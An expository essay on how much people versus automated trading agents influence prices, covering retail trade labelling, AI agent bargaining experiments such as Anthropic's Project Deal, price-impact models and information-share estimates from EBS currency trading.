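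The fraction of a cent also suggests whether the saver bought or sold. In the small order book, where the bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53, a wholesaler might sell to the saver at $1.5295, just under a whole cent, and buy from another saver at $1.5005, just over one. The method counts trades with fractions above 0.6 of a cent as purchases and those with fractions between zero and 0.4 as sales, and ignores those in the middle.

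The method fails when the wholesaler offers an even better price. If the saver buys at $1.522, the fraction of a cent is 0.2 and the method records a sale, although the price is well above the midpoint of $1.515.

Barber, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A (Sub)penny for Your Thoughts*, measured the method's errors by placing about 85,000 trades of their own through six brokerage accounts. The method identified only 35 percent of the trades as retail, and it got the direction wrong for 28 percent of those. For 30 percent of the stocks, the resulting measure of whether households were buying or selling was uninformative. Comparing each price with the midpoint of the bid and ask quotes cut the error in direction to 5 percent, but it did not identify the trades the method had missed.

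Suppose households place 100 orders for a stock, all of them purchases of the same size. At the average error rates, the original method identifies 35 of them, labels about 25 as purchases and 10 as sales, and gives an order flow of plus 15. With the midpoint correction, it identifies the same 35 and gives about plus 31 or 32. Because the original labels measure households' buying badly, a study that used them could easily conclude that this buying hardly matters.

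Even a perfectly accurate retail label would not show that a person typed the order. When a household's AI agent sends a market order through the same broker a person would use, a wholesaler may fill it at the same fraction of a cent as a typed order.

### How much firms and households hand over

Automated execution, in which software works out how to carry out a trade, was nearly universal in some markets years ago; the EBS figure for 2017 was over 95 percent. It differs from automated choice, in which software decides what to buy or sell. The 2026 figures on automated choice are counts of firms and accounts, not trades.

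Nearly half of the capital markets firms in one survey had generative AI in production, according to *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026). As the title indicates, this doesn't mean the firms let it trade, since a program that summarises company reports for an analyst also counts as in production. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advised treating banks' claims of AI adoption with caution because the banks lack a clear definition of it. *Agentic risk management could arrive 'sooner than we think'* (Lipsky, 2026) reported from an industry conference that the models were already capable enough and that the obstacle was the banks' own systems and governance.

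Professional traders think their jobs are safe for a while. They told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that agents might go rogue and that relationships between people are valuable in trading. They would probably think their jobs were safe even if they weren't, but they also know what their employers currently allow.

Households can delegate more of the decision with less paperwork. By late September 2026, only about half a percent of Robinhood's customers had opened accounts for agents. If those accounts produced all of the agents' transactions on the platform, each averaged close to 200 a day. Customers have the option to approve every trade, but few people are likely to do that 200 times a day, so agents are probably choosing much of this activity themselves within limits that customers set beforehand.

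The cryptocurrency exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have also added agents. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain data company Nansen, predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028, but says the turning point has not yet come. Svanevik's industry would gain from this change.

### When agents bargain for people

To find out whether an agent's trades follow its owner's wishes, someone has to change the agent or the wishes and see what happens to the trades. Adoption figures cannot show this. *Project Deal* (2026), by Kevin Troy and three colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed the agent in trades of real goods.

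In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how it should bargain. Each employee's agent then traded with the others for a week on the company's messaging system, with $100 to spend. No agent consulted its owner before closing a deal. The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and in the other two each employee had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in their belongings and swapped them.

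Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike, traded between the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus agents also closed about two more deals per person.

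The employees who owned the agents did not notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could be due to chance.

That may not be surprising, since a used bike has no posted price, and both $38 and $65 can look reasonable to someone who sees only one of them. A saver who buys shares can check the price against the public quote, but can't learn from any quote whether a better agent would have bought a different share.

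The bargaining instructions made little detectable difference. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of it came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. The numbers people gave their agents therefore seem to have affected the deals, while instructions about manner mostly affected the conversation, as when one employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck and got one.

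The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models, because Anthropic assigned models at random but let people choose their own instructions. People who ask for hard bargaining may own different things from people who want to be nice to their colleagues. A sample of 69 volunteers from one AI company could also miss a moderate effect.

In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book, and their agents traded the books after a five-minute chat about what each employee liked to read. The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with other models and other instructions, and again found that the model affected the outcome of the negotiations more than the instructions did.

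The employees had also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well each agent understood its owner. The agents put 61 percent of pairs of books in the owner's order, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues also report that, on a scale built from people's own rankings, the 201 participants ended at 0.55 when 0.89 was attainable. Agents' imprecise knowledge of what their owners wanted accounted for 85 percent of that 0.34 gap, and perfect trading by the same agents would have closed only about 0.05 of it. In *Project Deal*, an employee whose agent had too little information ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

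How much the model matters also depends on the rules of the market, which neither the owner nor the agent sets. Chen and colleagues simulated a market in which Claude agents bet on whether datasets would be released by a certain date, while a separate program supplied news. When the news program earned money for new evidence, people with the stronger model made 12.5 units more profit per round than people with the weaker one. When it earned money for every report, including repeats, the gap shrank to 2.9 units, which was too small to distinguish from zero in the six simulated worlds.

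The claim that a delegated order is still a human one therefore holds best for what people put up for sale and the prices they name. It is much weaker for what an agent buys after a short conversation, and for the last few dollars of the price, which depended more on the choice of model than on the owner's instructions. The owners in *Project Deal* did not choose the model.

A broker that runs trading agents could apply the same test to its customers' instructions. It would save the market data an agent received, change one sentence of the customer's request, and run the agent again to see whether it places a different order. An exchange's records cannot show whether the change would alter the order, because they contain only the orders the agent sent.

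## Price impact: what one order does to the price

An exchange's records show how the price changed after each order, and this change is the order's price impact. Economists split it into a permanent part and a transitory part that later reverses.

Suppose the midpoint for a company's shares is $100.00 when a person sends a market order to buy. The midpoint jumps to $100.10 and settles at $100.04 a few minutes later. At this price, one cent is one basis point, or a hundredth of one percent. The total impact is 10 basis points, of which 4 are permanent and 6 are transitory.

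The transitory part often comes from whoever sold the shares. A market-making firm that has sold more than it wanted to will quote higher prices for a while to attract sellers, then lower them once it has bought the shares back. Part of the increase is permanent if other traders decide the shares are worth more than they had thought.

Researchers can't split the impact of a single purchase this way with much confidence, because news and other orders also move the price during those few minutes. They average over thousands of purchases so that the unrelated moves roughly cancel out. They also have to decide how long to wait before measuring, since a change that looks permanent after ten minutes may be gone by the following week.

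Part of the impact comes from other traders' reactions. Tóth, Eisler and Bouchaud (2017), in *The short-term price impact of trades is universal*, studied trades in 98 American stocks made by their employer, the Paris investment firm Capital Fund Management. When the firm bought, other traders also bought for about the next two trades. A weaker flow of selling then lasted at least a hundred trades. If the firm's purchase caused those reactions, the counterfactual definition counts them as part of the firm's influence.

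### Kyle's model

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) explains why an anonymous order can change what other traders think a share is worth. Its model has an insider who knows the share's true value, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price. *Uniqueness of Equilibrium in the Kyle (1985) Model* (Roşu, 2012) works through the version with one round of trading.

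Before trading, everyone but the insider believes the share's value has mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. The insider knows the true value v and buys x shares. The noise traders together buy u shares, where u has mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The market makers see only the total, y = x + u. Competition leaves them no profit, so they set the price at their best estimate of v given y.

Start by guessing that the price rises in a straight line with total buying:

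price = p₀ + λy

The coefficient λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. The insider expects the noise traders to cancel out, so the insider's expected profit is (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is highest when

x = (v − p₀)/(2λ)

The insider stops there because each further share would raise the price of all the others. The market makers know that the insider trades this way. Their best estimate of v therefore rises with y at a rate equal to the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y. Writing β for 1/(2λ), that gives

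λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

Replacing β with 1/(2λ) and solving for λ leaves

λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)

If p₀ is $100, σᵥ is $1 and σᵤ is 10,000 shares, then λ is half a cent per hundred shares. An insider who knows that the share is worth $101 buys 10,000 shares, which moves the price to $100.50 on average, halfway to the true value. A noise trader who buys 2,000 shares to fill a gap in a portfolio raises the price by 10 cents, as an insider buying 2,000 would, because the market makers cannot tell them apart. The noise trader's effect disappears once the true value becomes public.

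The formula also shows why a rise in impact per order is poor evidence that people as a group have gained influence. If many savers leave the market and σᵤ falls to 5,000 shares, λ doubles, and a purchase of 2,000 shares moves the price by 20 cents. The people who stayed know no more than before, but each of their orders has twice the impact.

In real markets, impact is neither proportional to order size nor fully permanent. *Price Impact* (2009) suggests that treating impact as linear and permanent may make sense only for averages over about a day or longer.

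### The square-root rule for large orders

For a large order that a fund carries out in slices, the usual rule is

impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

An order's price impact is Yσ√(Q/V), where Q is the size of the whole order, V is the number of shares the market trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move), and Y is a constant of about one half. If a fund manager buys 390,000 shares of a stock that trades 39 million shares and typically moves by 2 percent a day, the impact is 0.5 × 2 percent × √0.01, or 10 basis points. An order four times as large would move the price by 20 basis points, only twice as much, so the first quarter of a large order accounts for half of its impact.

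Earlier estimates were consistent with each market having its own exponent, rather than the square root's 0.5. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) cites exponents of about 0.5 for Madrid and 0.7 for London. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used much better data, covering every account that traded liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over about eight years. They treated successive market orders from one account in the same direction as slices of one large order. The exponent averaged 0.489 across 2,299 sets of stock data. Their simulations with a true exponent of exactly 0.5 also produced 0.489, because the samples are finite. When they estimated the exponent separately for each of 1,293 active traders, it averaged 0.493.

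*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.50 for 1,012 reconstructed orders in Apple shares. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.32 to 0.66, which rules out impact proportional to order size. The impact of very small orders, however, is roughly proportional to size.

How fast an order is executed seems to have surprisingly little effect on its price impact. According to *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026), an order that makes up 0.1 percent of the market's trading while it runs has essentially the same impact as an order of the same size that makes up 1 percent and finishes in a tenth of the time.

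Researchers still disagree about why the rule holds. In *Diffusive in plain sight*, Bonart (2026) starts from the fact that price changes are hard to predict. If a fund's steady buying made prices predictable, other traders would profit from the pattern until it disappeared. The fund's impact would then build up like a series of random steps, whose typical total grows with the square root of their number. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this gives the typical size of a fluctuation, whereas the rule concerns the average move in the direction of the order. They find it implausible that traders could work out when an anonymous order had begun, which Bonart's argument would require to explain that average move.

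They prefer an explanation based on the volumes that traders exchange. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) also favours a mechanical cause, because in Tokyo the price impact of even the individual slices of a large order follows a square-root law.

The dispute over what causes price impact matters for measuring influence. If the cause is mechanical, even a trader who knows nothing moves the price, and the trader is responsible for that move. If impact reflects information, some of the move might have happened without the trader's order. Bonart's theory allows for both, and in it impact is closer to proportional to order size when the trader has strong information about where the price is going.

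The rule describes impact at its peak, around the time the order finishes. The price then falls back, and Bouchaud and colleagues report that the lasting impact of orders without information is close to zero. A fund that buys only to rebalance its portfolio could therefore move the price by 10 basis points in a day but have almost no lasting effect on it. This applies to single orders, and the effect may last much longer when many savers shift their money in the same direction.

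### Splitting the price second by second

High-frequency trading firms trade so often that it makes little sense to wait and see where the price settles after each order. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, used a state-space model instead, which estimates quantities that nobody can observe from ones that they can. It splits the price in each second into two parts:

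p(t) = m(t) + s(t)

Here p is the logarithm of the midpoint, m is the efficient price, and s is the pricing error. The efficient price changes only when something lasting happens:

m(t) = m(t−1) + κ × surprise(t) + μ(t)

The pricing error fades:

s(t) = φ × s(t−1) + ψ × flow(t) + υ(t)

"Flow" is the order flow of the group under study, and "surprise" is the part of it that the previous ten seconds of order flow did not predict. When the model includes two groups, the prediction comes from a vector autoregression, which forecasts each group's orders from both groups' recent orders. The terms μ and υ stand for everything else that moves the two parts of the price, and the model assumes they are uncorrelated with each other.

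In the opening example, the price just after the purchase is $100.10, which is the efficient price of $100.04 plus an error of 6 cents. If φ is 0.5, the error shrinks to 3 cents after one second and 1.5 cents after two, and the price approaches $100.04. The estimate of φ for large stocks was 0.49.

A positive κ means a group tends to buy when the efficient price is rising. A negative ψ means the group tends to buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high.

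The data came from Nasdaq, which labelled the trades of 26 high-frequency firms in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009. Brogaard and colleagues dropped two stocks and fitted the model separately for each remaining stock on each day. The firms accounted for about 42 percent of trading volume in large stocks and 18 percent in small ones. The table gives average coefficients in basis points per $10,000 of order flow.

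| Orders | κ, large stocks | ψ, large stocks | κ, medium stocks | ψ, medium stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders by high-frequency firms | 0.21 | −0.01 | 5.16 | −2.08 |
| Their market orders | 0.55 | −0.05 | 9.26 | −3.40 |
| Everyone else's market orders | 0.34 | −0.03 | 6.21 | −2.11 |
| Their limit orders | −0.55 | 0.08 | −10.71 | 3.94 |
| Everyone else's limit orders | −0.43 | 0.03 | −6.82 | 2.33 |

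When high-frequency firms used market orders to buy $10,000 more of a large stock than expected, its efficient price rose by 0.55 basis points on average, compared with 0.34 when other traders did the same. For limit orders, the relationship is reversed because better-informed traders trade against them. For example, someone who has offered to sell at $100.02 is most likely to find a buyer just before the price rises. For small stocks, the overall estimates for high-frequency firms were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

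The net order flow of high-frequency firms is the exact opposite of everyone else's, because trades within each group cancel out and every remaining trade has one side in each group. If high-frequency firms as a whole buy before prices rise, everyone else as a whole must have sold, whatever they knew. This pattern by itself therefore doesn't show that high-frequency firms set prices and everyone else interferes.

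In large stocks, high-frequency firms' market orders had more impact per dollar than everyone else's, but everyone else's varied more. Each group's market orders accounted for about 11 percent of the variance of changes in the efficient price. In small stocks, high-frequency firms' market orders accounted for about 8 percent and everyone else's for about 16 percent.

But "everyone else" includes automated traders as well as people. Pension funds' execution algorithms are in this group, and so are the fast trading desks of large banks such as Goldman Sachs, which Nasdaq could not separate from the banks' other business. The authors also say they do not know how the others would have behaved without the high-frequency firms.

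### Cause or forecast

The coefficients also don't show whether the orders caused the price changes. Brogaard and colleagues examined 209 announcements of economic news, such as home sales figures. After good news, high-frequency firms bought with market orders and prices kept rising for several seconds. The firms may have sped up the rise, but the good news would presumably have raised prices anyway, which is Hasbrouck's point about orders forecasting prices.

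Suppose the person in the opening example bought because of a news report, and software would have bought the same number of shares on the same report one second later. With the person's order, the midpoint jumps to $100.10 and settles at $100.04. Without it, the midpoint stays at $100.00 for one more second, then jumps to $100.10 when the software buys and settles at $100.04. A study of the actual prices would report a permanent impact of 4 basis points. But the person's order raised the price by 10 basis points for only one second and had no long-run effect on it. The order changed only when the price moved, and perhaps who made the profit.

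Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, simulated a market in which they knew the right answer. Hidden news both prompted purchases and raised the price directly. In simplified form,

price change = λ × order flow + γ × hidden news + noise

An ordinary regression of price changes on order flow can overstate or understate the true impact of an order, so its estimate is not a safe upper limit. The regression attributes some of the effect of news to order flow, and with the strongest direct effect of news tested, it overstated the impact by about 68 percent. When news had no direct effect on prices, it understated the impact by about 43 percent, because brief changes in order flow do not build up the full effect of a sustained order.

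There is some reason to think that most short-term impact is causal. *Price Impact* argues that when trading is anonymous, the market must react the same way, on average, to informed and uninformed trades that look alike. Tóth and colleagues' comparison supports this. Capital Fund Management made about 0.6 percent of the 520 million trades in their data. After the researchers allowed for the orders that tend to surround each trade, the firm's trades moved prices in much the same way as other trades. The firm's information showed up in prices only later, as a gradual drift over hundreds of trades in the direction it had traded.

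The drift seems to reflect forecasting, while the trades themselves appear to cause the immediate reaction. But the firm chose when to trade, so this is a comparison of two sets of trades, not an experiment.

### Ways to isolate the cause

A trading firm could run the coin-toss experiment on its own staff's orders, sending each one only if the coin lands heads. The average difference between prices after heads and prices after tails would be the influence of those orders. This comparison would account for software that was about to buy on the same news, because the software could still buy after tails. In the example, the difference would be about 10 basis points at first and zero after a few minutes.

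A different experiment would be to send orders at random moments. Since no news prompted these orders, no software is about to send the same ones. The experiment would show how the market reacts to a purchase, which is useful to a trader planning future orders, but not whether the purchases people actually choose to make change anything.

Either experiment measures brief effects much more precisely than lasting ones. If a price typically moves by 5 basis points over a few seconds, about 100 independent tosses give an estimate with a standard error of one basis point. Over a day in which the price typically moves by 2 percent, the same precision requires about 160,000 tosses. The firm would also have to give up half of the trades it wanted.

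Forced trades are cheaper to study, and they can show how much of the price impact remains when the trader has no information. For example, a pension fund that sells shares on the first of every month to pay pensions is not selling because it foresees a fall in the price. Bonart argues that much institutional trading, such as hedging and rebalancing, has little to do with short-term forecasts.

However, other traders may know the date and sell first, so part of the impact comes before the sale. Forced sales also tend to come at bad times. The fund company in the Flash Crash was selling to protect itself in an already volatile market, so its selling and the fall in prices partly had the same causes.

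A third method uses an instrument, which is something that changes how much people trade and has no other connection to the price. Suppose a broker's app fails for an hour, which prevents customers from buying 20,000 shares, and the price ends up on average 2 basis points lower than it would have been otherwise. Dividing the price difference by the number of shares gives an impact of 1 basis point per 10,000 shares for the customers whom the failure stopped. The calculation goes wrong if the failure also stops people from cancelling limit orders, or if big news caused the failure by overloading the app.

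Changes in an exchange's rules can serve a similar purpose. Brogaard and colleagues cite a study by Malinova, Park and Riordan of a change in message fees that led high-frequency firms to sharply reduce their activity. Spreads then widened, and trading costs rose for households and others. This is better evidence of causation than the state-space coefficients, but it shows how a whole group's activity affects trading costs rather than how one order affects the price.

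A simulator can show exactly what the price would have been without the order. Thumm and Chen ran a simulated exchange twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without. Over 1,000 pairs of runs, the order moved the price by an average of 0.28 of a standard deviation, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.50. This result applies to simulated traders with programmed reactions.

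In a real market, we can observe the price path with an order or without it, but not both, so a model has to supply the other. The model in *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) applies the same random shocks to the market with the order and the market without it. Such models can be badly wrong. When Thumm and Chen gave their neural network made-up purchases as input, it predicted price moves that had not happened.

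### The influence of one order

Price impact fits the formula for influence, where x is the order, x′ is no order and Y is the price after some interval. A good estimate therefore measures the exercised influence of one order on one outcome. The transitory part of the impact is also influence, but the permanent part matters more for decisions outside the market. Estimates of the permanent part are also the most easily inflated by forecasting.

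Price impact does not show whether it mattered that a person placed the order, because the same anonymous order from software would have moved the price about as much. Adding up the impacts of individual orders also does not measure the influence of people as a group. Under the square-root rule, one order for 400,000 shares moves the price only twice as far as one for 100,000. In Kyle's model, removing all the noise traders would change λ. A market could receive ten manual orders a day, each with the usual impact for its size, while automated agents accounted for nearly all of the price movement.

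## Information share: how much of price movement each group's orders explain

Economists compare people and automated agents by estimating each group's information share, the fraction of lasting price variation that a statistical model attributes to the group's orders. On the currency platform EBS, the information share of manual market orders fell from over 30 percent in 2008 to nearly zero in 2017. This is some of the most direct evidence that people have lost influence over prices in a major market, though its strength depends on what goes into the calculation.

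### Forecasting orders and prices together

The calculation starts with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that forecast several quantities from the recent past of all of them. Hasbrouck (1991), in *Measuring the Information Content of Stock Trades*, suggested modelling trades and quotes this way. A small version with invented numbers has one equation for the price and one for order flow:

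price change(t) = 0.10 × flow(t) − 0.02 × flow(t−1) + price surprise(t)

flow(t) = 0.5 × flow(t−1) + order surprise(t)

Price changes are in basis points, order flow is in millions of euros, and t counts short time intervals. The surprises are what the equations don't forecast. Models used in practice include data from dozens of past intervals, and they include past price changes in both equations.

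Now someone unexpectedly buys €1 million. The equations forecast what follows:

| Interval | Buying (€ million) | Price change | Total change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 later | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 later | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.145 |
| 3 later | 0.125 | 0.0075 | 0.1525 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

In the interval after the purchase, the extra buying adds 0.05 basis points to the price and 0.02 of the first rise reverses, for a net rise of 0.03. The purchase's permanent impact is the final total, 0.16 basis points. Including the later changes matters in practice because Hasbrouck found, in a sample of New York stocks, that a trade's full impact arrived only after a long delay.

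The price equation includes order flow from the current interval, but the order-flow equation does not include the current price change. This assumes that traders do not react to a price change within the same interval. If an interval lasts a tenth of a second, the assumption is safe for a person at a keyboard. But a fast program can see a price change and trade on it well within that time, so the model may attribute price moves to orders that were only reactions to them.

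### From impacts to shares

The next step is to account for the usual size of the surprises. If the typical order surprise, measured by its standard deviation, is €2 million, its permanent impact is 2 × 0.16, or 0.32 basis points. If the typical price surprise is 0.40 basis points, its permanent impact is also 0.40 basis points, because nothing in these two equations reverses it.

When surprises are unrelated to each other, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. The variance of lasting price changes is therefore 0.32² + 0.40², or about 0.26. Order flow accounts for 0.10 of that, so its information share is 39 percent. With several groups of traders, the formula is

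information share of group i = cᵢ² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

where cᵢ is the permanent impact of a typical surprise in group i's orders. The sum in the denominator also includes the price surprise. The ratio goes back to Hasbrouck (1991), in *The Summary Informativeness of Stock Trades*, who applied it to all trades together.

If typical surprises in manual orders, automated orders and everything else have permanent impacts of 3, 4 and 5 basis points, the squares are 9, 16 and 25, and the shares are 18, 32 and 50 percent. If the impact of manual orders then halves to 1.5 basis points, its square drops to 2.25 and the manual share falls to about 5 percent. The automated share rises to 37 percent, even though the impact of automated orders has not changed.

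A group whose typical impact has halved therefore appears to have lost nearly three quarters of its importance. The square root of the share, which is the group's typical impact as a fraction of the typical lasting price move, corrects most of this exaggeration. In this example, it falls from 42 to 23 percent.

A group's information share can also move in the opposite direction from the price impact of its orders. Hasbrouck found that trades on the New York Stock Exchange carried more information near the start of the day but accounted for a slightly smaller share of all the information reaching prices, because public news was also arriving faster.

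### Who gets credit for shared news

The formula works only if the surprises in the two groups' orders are uncorrelated, but people and programs often buy on the same news. Suppose a typical surprise in either group's orders permanently moves the price by one basis point, nothing else moves the price, and the correlation between the two groups' surprises is 0.5. The total variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5, or 3. If the researcher attributes the shared part of the surprises to manual orders, the manual share is (1 + 0.5)²/3, or 75 percent. If the researcher attributes it to automated orders, the manual share is 25 percent.

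In such cases researchers report the two extremes as bounds. Hasbrouck (2000) pointed out in *Stalking the “Efficient Price” in Market Microstructure Specifications* that collecting more days of data doesn't narrow the bounds, because the problem is not sampling error.

Dividing time more finely narrows the bounds on information share, since it shows who moved first. In *Price Discovery in High Resolution*, Hasbrouck (2017) compared quotes for IBM and Nvidia shares from the consolidated public feed with those from the faster feeds that exchanges sell directly. At one-second intervals, he could not tell the feeds' information shares apart. At 10-microsecond intervals, the direct feeds had essentially all of the information and the public feed almost none, although both reported the same quotes.

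Suppose a currency dealer draws the right conclusion from a news report half a second after a program does. Much as with the public feed, information share will attribute the price movement to the program, even though the dealer may be just as well informed.

### Ten years of currency trading on EBS

EBS records divide traders into three types. Manual traders, nearly all of whom work at banks, enter orders on a special keyboard. The other two types, bank algorithms and non-bank firms (mostly high-frequency traders), trade through a computer connection. The smallest possible trade is €1 million, so no household trades directly on EBS.

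Chaboud and colleagues estimated a separate model for every month from January 2008 to December 2017, using the busiest twelve hours of each weekday. The data contained snapshots of the best quotes every quarter of a second until August 2009 and every tenth of a second after that. They dropped the intervals in which nothing happened, and each forecast used the previous 50 of those that remained. Using 100 or 200 made little difference, but using only 10 changed the results substantially.

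To get a single share for each type instead of bounds, they assumed that the three types' orders do not affect one another within an interval. If a program buys 50 milliseconds after a dealer because the dealer bought, the model counts the program's effect on the price as the program's own, whereas the counterfactual definition would count it as part of the dealer's influence.

Over the decade, manual orders fell from about 65 to 15 percent of market order volume. Their information share fell from over 30 percent to near zero, while the shares of bank algorithms and high-frequency firms ended near where they started. As a result, the combined information share of all market orders dropped from between 40 and 50 percent to about 20 percent. Dollar-yen trading showed the same pattern.

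The study also gives exact shares for the ten trading days before each of four changes in the platform's rules. The last column shows the price movement that market orders did not explain in the model.

| Ten trading days before | Manual | Bank algorithms | High-frequency firms | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 26.0% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 54.3% |
| March 2011 | 15.0% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 49.8% |
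| September 2012 | 7.4% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 61.9% |
| March 2014 | 4.0% | 13.1% | 19.6% | 63.3% |

Between the first and last rows, the manual share fell by 85 percent, to 4 percent. Its square root fell by about three fifths, from 51 to 20 percent. That is still a large decline, but in early 2014 a typical surprise in manual orders moved the price by about a fifth of the typical lasting move, a larger effect than readers might infer from a 4 percent share.

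The finer snapshots from August 2009 may have shifted some information share towards faster traders, but they can't explain the fall from 15.0 to 4.0 percent, which happened entirely after the change.

Some of the platform's rules seem to have had a small effect on the manual share. When EBS cut the smallest price step to a tenth of its size in March 2011, the manual share fell from 15.0 percent in the ten days before to 12.6 percent in the ten days after. When it made the step five times larger in September 2012, the share rose from 7.4 to 10.1 percent. But when the quarter-second minimum life for limit orders took effect in June 2009, the share fell from 26.0 to 21.7 percent. Other events in those weeks could have contributed to any of these changes, and Chaboud and colleagues concluded that the rules do not explain the long decline.

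### From a falling share to human irrelevance

The argument that this study shows people to be irrelevant needs five premises:

1. Manual market orders explain almost none of the lasting movement in the exchange rate.
2. People affect the exchange rate only through orders that they enter by hand.
3. They affect it only through market orders, not limit orders.
4. The model accounts for all the ways in which orders move the price.
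5. Price movements over about half a minute are the ones that matter.

If all five premises are true, people had almost no influence on the euro-dollar rate by 2017. The study supports the premise about manual market orders well, but the other four are much weaker.

**Orders entered by hand.** During these years, large banks increasingly used algorithms to execute institutional investors' large trades, which Chaboud and colleagues say are widely viewed as informed. The orders banks still executed by hand were mostly less informed, such as a company's routine currency payments. When a pension fund decides to buy €500 million and its bank switches from a dealer to an algorithm, the manual share falls even though the same people at the fund made the same decision. The fund's order is now delegated, and how closely it follows the fund's wishes depends on the degree of delegation.

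This explanation is incomplete. If the informed orders had simply moved from manual entry to bank algorithms, the bank algorithms' share should have risen by about as much as the manual share fell. Between June 2009 and March 2014, the manual share fell by 22 points, but the bank algorithms' share rose by only 3.4. High-frequency firms gained 9.6 points and the "everything else" column gained 9.0.

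Some of the clients' information may be in that last column, because an execution algorithm can post limit orders where a dealer might have traded immediately. High-frequency firms may also have become better at detecting the clients' buying and moved the price first. Or the clients' information may have become less valuable. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and only the last would mean the clients had lost influence.

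When Chaboud and colleagues added limit orders to the model, they found that limit orders' share of lasting price variation rose from about 25 percent in 2008 to about 50 percent in 2017, while market orders' share fell from about 50 to 20 percent. The clearest rise was for limit orders that improved on the best available price, from about 15 to 25 percent. The records do not show who posted limit orders, so their share, the largest in 2017, cannot be broken down by type of trader.

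In 2017, people placed about 25 percent of executed limit orders by volume, down from about 70 percent. That is higher than their 15 percent share of market orders, but we can infer little from it about limit orders that were never executed. Programs can revise their quotes many times while a dealer types one, so they probably account for most of the price movement that limit orders explain.

In Canada, regulatory data did identify who posted each limit order. Brogaard and colleagues attributed roughly 30 percent of price discovery to high-frequency firms' limit orders and 15 percent to other traders' limit orders. High-frequency firms' market orders contributed less than half as much as their limit orders, and less than other traders' market orders did. A study of market orders alone would therefore have reversed the ranking given by limit orders. Identifying who posted the limit orders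 on EBS could also change the results there.

In the model, market and limit orders together explained about three quarters of the lasting price variation on EBS. Every price on EBS is somebody's order, so a complete model would explain all of the variation. Chaboud and colleagues attribute the remaining quarter to features missing from their equations, such as effects that are not proportional to order size.

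*The Conduits of Price Discovery* (Kwan, Philip and Shkilko, 2021) suggests what these features might be. For the 20 largest Australian stocks in early 2016, it estimated the permanent price impact of each kind of order under different market conditions, such as how wide the spread was and whether more buyers or sellers were waiting. The most detailed version had 90,000 combinations of order and conditions. The state of the order book mattered at least as much as the individual orders. Large purchases typically had a *negative* permanent impact when more sellers than buyers were already waiting.

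A linear model averages such cases with ordinary purchases, which understates the effect of both. It isn't known whether this hides more of people's influence or more of software's. The averaging could understate the influence of a dealer who waits for the right conditions. But high-frequency firms watch those conditions constantly, and Kwan and colleagues found that the conditions were related to nearly half of the information these firms' orders brought into prices.

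On EBS there was usually a trade or a change in the best quotes every 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, so the model's 50 intervals of history cover roughly 25 to 35 seconds. "Permanent" in this model means what the equations forecast from that much history. If European savers gradually move their pensions into American shares over two years, the model will split the shift into thousands of small surprises and not link any of them to the savers' decision.

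Estimates can be quite different over longer periods. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) followed prices for 60 days after unusual buying by foreign, institutional and individual investors. For institutions, the total impact after 60 days was about two fifths of the first-day impact. For individuals, the total impact was negative, because they tended to buy while prices were falling and prices kept falling.

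The information share formula squares the price change that follows each group's orders, so a group whose purchases reliably come before price falls gets as large a share as one whose purchases come before rises. The first group's orders help forecast the price, but few people would call that moving the market. The distinction between causing a price change and forecasting it applies to every group's share.

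The EBS study supports a narrower conclusion, that by 2017 the market orders bank dealers typed had almost no part in setting the euro-dollar rate from one half-minute to the next. The dealers did lose influence, but the study doesn't show whether the investors and companies they traded for lost it too.

### How often people trade, and how much each trade moves the price

An information share combines two quantities. The permanent impact of a typical surprise, c, is the impact of each million euros multiplied by the size of the typical surprise in order flow. For independent orders of equal size, this gives

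c² = number of orders × (impact of one order)²

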